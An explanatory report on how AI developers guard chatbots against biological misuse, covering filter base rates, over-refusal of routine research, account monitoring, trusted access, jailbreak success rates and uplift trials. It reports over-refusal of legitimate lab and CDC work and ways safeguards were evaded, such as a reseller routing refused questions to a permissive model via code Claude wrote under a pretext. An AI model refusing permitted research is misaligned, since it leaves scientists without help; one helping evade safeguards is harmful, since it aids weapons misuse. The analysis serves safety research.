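Even a good filter flags many honest users when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 people ask borderline questions about biology and 10 of them mean harm. A filter that catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 9 or 10 harmful users and about 20,000 honest ones.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a user means harm start at about 1 to 100,000. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. That is strong evidence by most standards, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 2,100. Nobody knows the true share of users who mean harm, but if it were 1,000 in a million, about one in 22 of the same filter's flags would be correct.

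Filtering may still be worthwhile despite these numbers. Refusing 2,100 harmless requests might be justified if it stopped one serious attack that needed the chatbot's help to succeed. But because so many harmless requests are flagged, a flag on its own is a poor reason to accuse anyone. Developers rarely send every flag to a person because 20,000 reviews, at five minutes each, would take nearly 1,700 hours.

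A developer can instead run a second check on only the flagged requests. If that check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 400 honest users and 9 harmful ones remain. A third would leave about 8 honest users and 8 or 9 harmful ones. Real checks do worse because their mistakes overlap. If one classifier wrongly flags a vaccine researcher's question, the next probably will too, unless it uses different information.

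Developers can judge a request regardless of the story that comes with it, watch an account over weeks, or give trusted access to scientists whose identity they have checked. OpenAI and Anthropic do all three.

### Judging the request and ignoring the story

If a safeguard depends only on the content of a request, Esvelt gets the same answer whether he poses as a crime writer or an ethicist or says who he is, so he gains nothing by lying. This kind of rule works from the first message, and the company doesn't need to collect any information about him. But it hinders scientists whose ordinary work sounds dangerous.

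Claude Fable 5 went on sale under a very broad rule of this kind. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. For the August 2026 update, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. The update helped students and doctors most, but Anthropic says Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

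A rule based on a request's content depends on judging that content correctly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI agents two sets of tasks written by 14 specialists. The 61 routine tasks came from published research but often contained alarming words. One, for example, resembled work on an antivenom and mentioned a toxin. The 46 "red-team" tasks were fictional and sounded ordinary, with the hazard hidden in an attached file or in something the agent had to work out. Jens Kuhn, who reviewed the chatbot transcripts for The New York Times, co-wrote the study.

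The researchers tested 16 set-ups, each pairing a model with software that lets it open files and use tools, and ran every task three times. Across the set-ups, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for concealed hazards. Nearly every set-up refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards.

Like the novelist's story, a refusal doesn't show whether a request is harmful if the system blocks harmless and harmful work equally often. The set-ups that refused more harmless tasks also refused more harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.91, and Wintermute and colleagues concluded that most systems were reacting to surface wording. Most of the refusals came from the companies' outer filters, before the model began to reason about the task. For example, the filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%.

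The test was deliberately hard. Its routine tasks were full of words that trigger filters and its hazardous tasks were worded to avoid them, so a typical laboratory would probably see fewer refusals than the test produced. Wintermute and colleagues also say the routine tasks are not perfectly safe, and that a developer could have reason to refuse some of them. Even so, a filter that blocks antivenom work and misses a hazard in an attached file is not separating good purposes from bad ones.

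Letting the model think first may help. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were just given the task. The gain is small and based on few unblocked runs. A later model, Grok 4.6, did much better. Its maker, xAI, reports that it was the only system to score above 50% on both sets of tasks. LatchBio, which helped develop the benchmark, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning, and that its scores on LatchBio's other biology tests did not suffer. A score just above 50% would still leave many mistakes of both kinds.

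These mistakes can affect the people a company would most like to help. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during an outbreak. The article doesn't explain which model they used, how long the block lasted or whether it delayed their work, so the damage is unknown. But a filter that can't identify users has no way to treat government scientists doing their jobs differently from anyone else. BioTIER found the same trade-off in single questions, where the most cautious model refused nearly a quarter of the harmless ones.

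### Watching an account over weeks

A long series of messages can reveal what a single message doesn't. OpenAI relies on this when it monitors accounts. NTI's *Risky Business* cites OpenAI's estimate that the questions needed to make a weapon would probably stretch over weeks or months.

Weak clues add up quickly if they are independent. Suppose each of a user's messages is only 1.2 times as likely to come from someone who means harm as from an honest person. One such message is very weak evidence, but sixty give a combined ratio of about 56,000, enough to raise the chance that the user means harm from 1 in 100,000, as in the earlier example, to more than 1 in 3. In reality the messages are not independent, because a scientist working on one alarming project, or a novelist writing a book about a plague, will send many alarming messages about it. Monitoring therefore works best on people whose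 questions don't fit any single honest project.

To watch an account, a company also has to keep what its users write. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for its most capable biology model, lists a default retention period of 30 days for safety monitoring. Some customers, such as drug companies with unpublished results, would rather leave no record with an outside firm. Anthropic is developing automated monitoring of messages stored on the customer's own computers, which would let Anthropic look for misuse without keeping the text.

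Accounts are also easy to replace and share. A person who spreads questions over several accounts, or buys access through a reseller with many customers, leaves no clear record in any one account. Anthropic encountered both problems in 2026.

### Five scientists whose purposes nobody could establish

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research in *Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI*. The people involved were working scientists, so they did not have to pretend to be. The company did not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger.

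One investigation began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would have altered a virus in ways that could assist vaccine research or make the virus more dangerous. The application looked civilian, but a military research institute was to carry out the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. When Claude was likely to refuse a question, the platform sent it to a more permissive model from another company. Claude had written much of the code for this because the developer used the pretext of reducing over-refusal, and the coding request itself contained no dangerous biology.

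Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform. The operator was back within days.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company estimates that their help was mainly clerical. A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the same knowledge can be used to weaken or strengthen a virus. A monitor that needs weeks of messages would have had only an hour's worth, mixed with messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

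The remaining two scientists worked on toxins, largely with medical aims such as new painkillers. Anthropic's classifier let most of this through because the company built it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. One of the scientists told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain substances vague in progress reports for a national research programme. That could indicate a weapons project or an ordinary wish to protect unpublished work.

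Anthropic closed the toxin researchers' accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it did not have to decide what the research was for. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in all five cases the company suspected links to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate concealment of location and identity, or both. Concealment is strong evidence that someone is breaking the access rules but much weaker evidence of a harmful purpose, because a cancer researcher in the same country would also have to hide their location and identity to use Claude.

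Scientists may not know that their work is for a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, and some learned the truth only when they were promoted to an inner circle. A chatbot could question such a scientist at length, get only sincere answers and still help to build a weapon.

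The five cases were also unusual. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, highlight the company's caution that the five cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone can't prevent the harms of advanced biology while allowing its benefits, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' strongest biological abilities. That conclusion suits Anthropic, which already runs a trusted access programme. But the toxin cases support the narrower point that reading the text more carefully would not have settled what the work was for.

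### Giving verified scientists more access

Trusted access makes a claim of expertise expensive to fake. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission. The applicant is also asked to confirm that the organisation has:

- a way for staff to report misconduct
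- controls against misuse by insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access
- a named person who oversees use of the programme

The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end access whenever it thinks safety requires it. To get access, a lone impostor would need a convincing institution and cooperative colleagues. If half of honest virologists could complete the process and only one impostor in a hundred could, an honest virologist would be 50 times as likely as an impostor to pass. Both are about equally likely to say they are virologists, so the claim alone barely helps to tell them apart.

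Companies reserve their strongest biology tools for vetted customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (April 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, only through trusted access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and has a separate application route for life scientists.

Many honest people can't qualify for special-access programmes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, but it is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A graduate student with a side project, a retired virologist or a small laboratory in a poor country may have a good reason to ask but no compliance officer to vouch for it. These programmes don't cover novelists either. The companies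 decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, and they don't have to explain their decisions to those they reject.

Verification establishes who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do. A scientist can misuse genuine credentials, and a Biopreparat researcher might have passed the checks if the institute's country was on the approved list. The risk grows if the company turns off classifiers for approved customers, because the model's own refusals may then fail, as they did in SecureBio's test of an early GPT-6.2 Astra. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that companies add oversight wherever they relax restrictions.

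The designs treat the same people very differently:

| Who is asking | If the company judges content | If it watches accounts | If it verifies scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Gets a scene but no method | May attract a review during a long project | Can't apply, but seldom needs to |
| University virologist | Loses help with some ordinary work | May attract repeated reviews | Gets help after the paperwork |
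| Scientist without an institution | Loses the same help | May attract repeated reviews | Probably can't qualify |
| Novice who means harm | Meets a refusal, unless a jailbreak works | Risks detection by persisting | Can't qualify without a convincing cover |
| State scientist with a hidden purpose | Gets help with work that looks medical | Can use resellers and new accounts | May qualify in a permitted country |

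The table suggests applying content rules to the general public, verifying professionals, and monitoring both groups, which is roughly what the large companies now do. This approach mainly disadvantages scientists who don't belong to an institution. Its main weakness is that it doesn't guard against misuse by scientists who work for a state.

### How well safeguards hold under attack

All of these designs assume that a safeguard still works when someone tries to defeat it. The longest public record of such attempts is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute's experts measured how long they took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The institute expects that a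 novice would need far longer.

Over the same period, the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Safeguards also improved unevenly. Basic, widely known attacks broke some recent systems, while others took many hours to break. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and the institute attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

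Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with biological weapons. For the three models with the newest biology results, all from November 2026, that chance was between 2.9% and 6.2%. In a Gray Swan contest held the same month, which also covered other harms, the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

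A low success rate per attempt protects a model only if attempts are difficult or risky to repeat. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 24 tries at a 2.9% success rate, or 11 tries at 6.2%. The Next Web reports that Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, says no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user. Account monitoring can't establish a user's purpose, but it is valuable because each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the user. Gray Swan's biology scores measure single attempts, so they don't include that protection.

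These figures also don't cover plain questions asked under a pretext, because they come from jailbreaks. The UK institute noticed that even in well-defended subjects, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. That is closer to what Esvelt found, but the institute doesn't say how often it happened.

An attacker can also switch to a different model. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the best open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) refused less than half of the dangerous questions. SecureBio estimates that such models are only about four months behind the leading closed ones, and argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are free. The UK institute is more hopeful, since even a short delay gives governments and companies time to prepare. Verification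 has the same limit as other safeguards, because people can run an open-weight model on their own computers without applying for access.

### What would settle the question

A company that asks a model the same questions with and without a pretext, to see whether the pretext changes the answers, should include harmless questions too. Otherwise a model that refused every novelist would get a perfect score. *Towards a Common Standard* proposes shared tests that report false positives as well as missed hazards, with separate results for each version of a model that a company offers. A single score can't describe both the public product and the version that approved laboratories use.

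Monitoring and verification are harder to test, and according to the same report, current evaluations mostly leave them out. A company could let outside testers imitate a suspicious project for several weeks without warning the staff who review accounts. During the same weeks, real scientists with alarming but legitimate projects would do their normal work. The company would learn how many of each group its reviewers stopped. For trusted access, testers could submit applications from invented laboratories alongside real ones from small institutions and see which the company approved.

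Companies already have some of the most useful numbers. They could publish how many users their biology filters flag each month, how many of those users a person reviews, how many lose their accounts, and how many regain them on appeal. These totals would reveal nothing about how to evade a filter. They would replace the invented figures in the million-user example with measured ones, except for the number of users who mean harm.

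No test of a chatbot can determine that number or the purpose of the scientist who kept the toxins vague. To learn the scientist's purpose, someone would have to see the laboratory, its funding and its other work. Anthropic shared its findings on the reseller platform with government authorities, who have ways to investigate such things that a software company lacks.

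## Do a chatbot's answers make biological harm more likely?

A chatbot's answer adds to the danger only if the person who received it would have done worse without it. A conversation can't show that, because it has no comparison group. An uplift study gives the same task to people with a chatbot and people without one, and compares how they do.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people of similar ability and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time limit and internet access, and one group also gets a chatbot. If participants chose their own group, the keener or more computer-literate ones might all pick the chatbot, and their success would make it look more useful than it was.

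Graders then mark the work without knowing which group it came from, so their opinion of chatbots can't affect the scores. In the best studies, researchers also register their main measure of success in advance. Otherwise they could take twenty measurements and report only the one that looked striking by chance.

A transcript can make a chatbot seem more helpful than it was. In the largest laboratory trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 69% of the novices who had chatbots managed to grow human cells, compared with 55% of those who had only the internet. Many of the successful chatbot users could have produced a transcript in which a beginner asks for help, gets it and succeeds. But if the groups were otherwise alike, about four in five of the successful chatbot users would have succeeded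 anyway, and no one could tell from their transcripts which ones.

### The first studies tested planning

RAND published an early uplift study in January 2024. It recruited 15 teams of three people and asked each to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Every team had the internet. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot, and another had a different chatbot. The evaluators found no significant difference between the plans written with and without chatbots, and they judged none of the plans likely to succeed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists a p-value of 0.64 for a 15-team study that matches RAND's. If chatbots made no difference, there would be a 64% chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the study found.

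OpenAI had biology experts and students work alone to find the key information for a single scenario. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

Walsh thought both organisations claimed too much. RAND announced that chatbots did not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group, but its teams had only written plans. OpenAI had tested whether people could find information, not whether they could create a threat. Both studies were also small enough to miss a real difference. OpenAI's scoring may also have hidden a difference, because participants who missed an early step got no credit for getting later steps right.

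The sharpest dispute was over OpenAI's statistics. Researchers who test several outcomes often correct for this by setting a stricter standard for statistical significance, because one outcome may appear significant by chance. OpenAI applied this correction and found nothing significant. Critics said the correction was inappropriate, and without it the result would have counted as evidence that the chatbot helped.

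RAND added a team partway through its study, after noticing that some of the others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The new team had long experience with language models and scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. Its members were also good at reading scientific papers, so their skill with chatbots may not explain the gap. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Similarly, who was asking could have mattered more than the chatbot in conversations held by Esvelt or David Relman.

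Walsh says both reports acknowledged their limits. Later trials provide a fuller answer to him, and suggest that the early results were already going out of date. In 2025 Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, the uplift ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the stronger Claude Opus 4, whereas an Anthropic trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts the year before had found no significant uplift. Anthropic presents its result as an update to a 2023 experiment of similar design, almost certainly RAND's.

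These trials still measured only plans, and the company ran them on its own product. Some developers also continue to draw the kind of conclusion that Walsh criticised. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection had a few novices plan how to recreate a dangerous virus using either its Beam model or another company's model, Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. Reflection says the result was not statistically significant and the sample contained a large outlier, yet it concludes that neither model offers novices material help. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a trial too small to detect an effect can't rule one out, and a comparison of two chatbots can't show how either compares with a search engine.

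### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested people's hands-on skills. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using a chatbot.

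Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Three of their five tasks, the core tasks, stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Staff taught only safety. Participants had to find out which methods and equipment to use, and pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

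Samples were graded blind. Participants submitted them under code names, two couriers who did no grading collected them, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing. The researchers registered their main measure, success in all three core tasks, before the trial began.

By that measure the chatbots made no detectable difference. Four people with chatbots completed the core tasks, and five without. The rates for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial:

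| Task | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the chatbot group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in that task widened to 80% versus 63%, which was significant. But people who drop out can differ from those who stay, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the full groups.

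Nine successes are very few to draw a conclusion from. The ratio between the groups' success rates on the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots could have cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without them or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that if chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

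The researchers afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the chatbot group completed each step, except the last one in assembling DNA. Because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, it is weaker evidence than the main result. Together, the figures still suggest that chatbots gave novices a modest amount of help in mid-2025, and a very large effect is unlikely.

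AI companies helped fund the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. Jens Kuhn, who later reviewed chatbot transcripts for The New York Times, also sat on the board.

### Why the chatbots helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and watching. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single chatbot, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The people with chatbots also lost confidence in them between weeks two and eight, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

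The novices may also have used the chatbots badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, though the models could interpret images. But people who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, which is evidence against this explanation.

A third explanation is that the chatbots were often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right components and method, which they could do at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group who had requested the right components. But many had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could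 be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% (12 in 56) suggested by the original count.

The higher figure is an upper limit, since people who solved the puzzle were probably more capable in general. Still, bad advice is a less lasting obstacle than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They think a new trial with more advanced models could find more uplift. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the models the UK AI Security Institute tested answered biology questions better than before but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

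Tacit knowledge may also protect people less than they assume. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half the novices without chatbots learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists usually learn from a mentor. All eight people in Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot also did surprisingly well, with or without Claude, although their tasks were fairly basic. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity specialists should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe. But in Hong's trial, fewer than one novice in five managed either of the other two core tasks in eight weeks. The researchers had also provided a working laboratory and materials, and they didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into one project.

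### Novices who worked at a computer

The results look very different when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on questions and design problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with chatbots and without them. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one coding task each, either with chatbots or without them.

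The novices got about 5% of the answers right with only the internet and just over 17% with chatbots, so their accuracy was about three and a half times as high with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. Novices with chatbots also beat experts without chatbots on three of the four test sets that had expert scores.

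The chatbots made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where the group without them scored slightly higher. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the task, finding it. If so, chatbots helped novices mainly to locate and assemble knowledge. Jasper Götting, a co-author, stresses that ability when people say that the facts are already public.

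Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues want in such studies. The models often beat the novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices with chatbots scored 25%. The novices were also overconfident. When those with chatbots said they were completely certain, they were right less than half the time, and in a laboratory a confident mistake can waste weeks of work.

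In Zhang and colleagues' most alarming finding, 89.6% of the participants who had chatbots gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This is not enough to support the researchers' conclusion that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. They mostly searched what participants had written for signs of difficulty, which would miss a refusal that nobody mentioned. The participants were also answering test questions, many of which a chatbot may have had no reason to refuse. The finding does show that safeguards seldom got in the way of this kind of work in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the stricter ones companies have added since.

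Chatbots most likely helped so much more here than in the laboratory because they can answer a written question almost entirely by themselves, while a person still has to keep the cells alive in a laboratory experiment. The participants may also explain part of the difference, since some of those in the computer-based study had experience testing AI models. The difference isn't due to better models, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

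### What a high virology score leaves out

One of the eight test sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which companies and evaluators often cite as evidence of dangerous ability. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory and lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the correct ones. Novices with the internet scored 5%, experts 22% and novices with chatbots 28%. OpenAI's o3, working alone, beat 94% of the virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. SecureBio puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61%.

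The experts who wrote the questions had already noticed what had gone wrong, chosen the details that mattered and described them in technical language. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know that it has failed, let alone which details to mention. The test also supplies the possible answers, while a beginner has to judge whether the chatbot's one suggestion makes sense. These scores therefore don't show that anyone with a chatbot now has a better virologist at their side than most laboratories employ. SecureBio's scores also exclude refusals, so they overstate what an ordinary user would get.

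METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator that helped to run the laboratory trial, notes that when models did worse than experts on such tests, companies could use the results to help rule out serious danger. Models now beat the experts, so the results can no longer help rule it out, and a further rise in score from 58% to 61% doesn't show whether a person with the model could do anything new.

### Help to skilled people is harder to measure

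Experts worry at least as much about people with some training as about novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more from a chatbot than a novice does, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field could use one to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists in the field itself would mostly gain speed, breadth and help when something goes wrong.

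Fair trials are much harder to set up for experts than for novices. METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than undergraduates. Researchers can check whether a novice has grown healthy cells, but new research has no answer key, so other experts have to judge it. The trial itself also becomes a hazard if the experts taking part make real progress on a dangerous problem.

Anthropic avoids the last difficulty by using harmless stand-ins. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which experts had 16 hours to do a research task with Claude Mythos 5.2. One task was about viruses that infect only bacteria, and the other was about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an earlier estimate of 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they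 could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

The passages that Mowshowitz quotes describe no comparison group, so these figures depend on people's guesses about how they would have done without the model. The laboratory trial suggests that such guesses are unreliable. People without chatbots seem to have overestimated how much one would have helped, since those who had them were disappointed, and both specialists and practised forecasters had expected chatbots to more than double the success rate. The graders have given no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 often overstated how new its ideas were.

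### From uplift to risk ratings

Even a large uplift would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor, because few people try and laboratory work is only part of what they would have to do. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* said they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found that chatbots made novices five times as successful. This is opinion, and the forecasters had overestimated the results of the first trial, but it is one of the few attempts to connect uplift to the likelihood of an outbreak.

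Developers have to rate their models' risk, and Anthropic uses two thresholds to do so. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it decided Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2.

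OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The next level up is "Critical", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a separate group of tests for it.

Neither a high rating nor the precautionary safeguards of 2025 mean that a company has shown its model to be dangerous. Outsiders have trouble checking how companies decide on a rating. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but he complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what result would have put it above, and he doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1, criticised Anthropic for depending on exercises that need a lot of human labour, and knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

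### The study that would settle the most

Repeating the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 would be valuable, but a trial of complete beginners would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate.

A trial of people with some training could be much smaller. If 30% of biology graduates could complete the core tasks with the internet alone, researchers could detect a rise to 60% with about 40 people in each group, or a rise to 45% with about 160. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some training may also gain more from a chatbot than novices do.

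Such a trial should have three groups. The first would have only the internet. The second would also have the public version of a chatbot, with every safeguard on, and could tell it any story about who they were and why they were asking. The third would have the same model with its safeguards off. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much the model can help. The second group's results would show how much of that help people can still get by using a pretext. Hong and colleagues could not measure this, because they turned the classifiers off for everyone who had a chatbot.

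Marshall and colleagues call uplift studies expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and doubt that they can replace tests of the model alone. METR is more optimistic about the cost. The first laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions, and adding another model costs little once the participants are in place. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, and four people worked on that trial for over a year. Speed is a bigger problem because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was running.

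METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, separately from product launches, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. If a trial showed a serious effect, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it already sells. Models whose files people can download would need testing before release, because the company couldn't tighten the safeguards on copies people already have. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to think in advance about what result would make them switch the safeguards on.

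## How much of this testing should be made public?

Kevin Esvelt withheld the conversations he considered most dangerous, so readers have to trust him about what may be the strongest evidence for his warning. A 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues does name the pathogens that chatbots suggested to the MIT class. This lets virologists judge the answers, but it may also help an attacker. Companies face the same choice about what to publish, and they have an additional reason for secrecy because it spares them embarrassment.

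### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types he describes can occur in a chatbot transcript. A working laboratory protocol is a data hazard because its details are dangerous. A new plan of attack can be an idea hazard even without details, if a capable reader could work them out. A list of the threats that most worry experts is an attention hazard, even if every item is already public, because it helps an attacker choose among many options.

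Deleting the protocol from a transcript removes only part of the danger. Google's reply that its answers to Esvelt were public information also addresses only part of it, because drawing attention to public facts can still be dangerous.

Attention hazards are a real risk, because public concern about biological weapons has led others to pursue them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Japan took the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought them useful, and began developing its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

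Secrecy can also make a false alarm harder to correct. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because no treatment existed, which also limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism that made the toxin, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the alarm was probably false. A frightening chatbot transcript could mislead people in the same way if hardly anyone is allowed to read it.

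Lewis and colleagues also think the right amount of openness depends on who might misuse the information. A few sophisticated attackers would probably discover an easily found fact themselves, so publishing it adds little risk and may help defenders. If the worry is a large number of unskilled people, publishing even an easily found fact may remove an obstacle for many of them. A tester who warns that chatbots could help novices therefore has a strong reason not to publish the chatbot's answers.

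### The case for publicity

Publicity can pressure a company that has done too little about a private warning. David Relman, for example, considered the response to his test inadequate. It is hard to say how well this pressure works. Google told The New York Times that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, but it might have made that change anyway.

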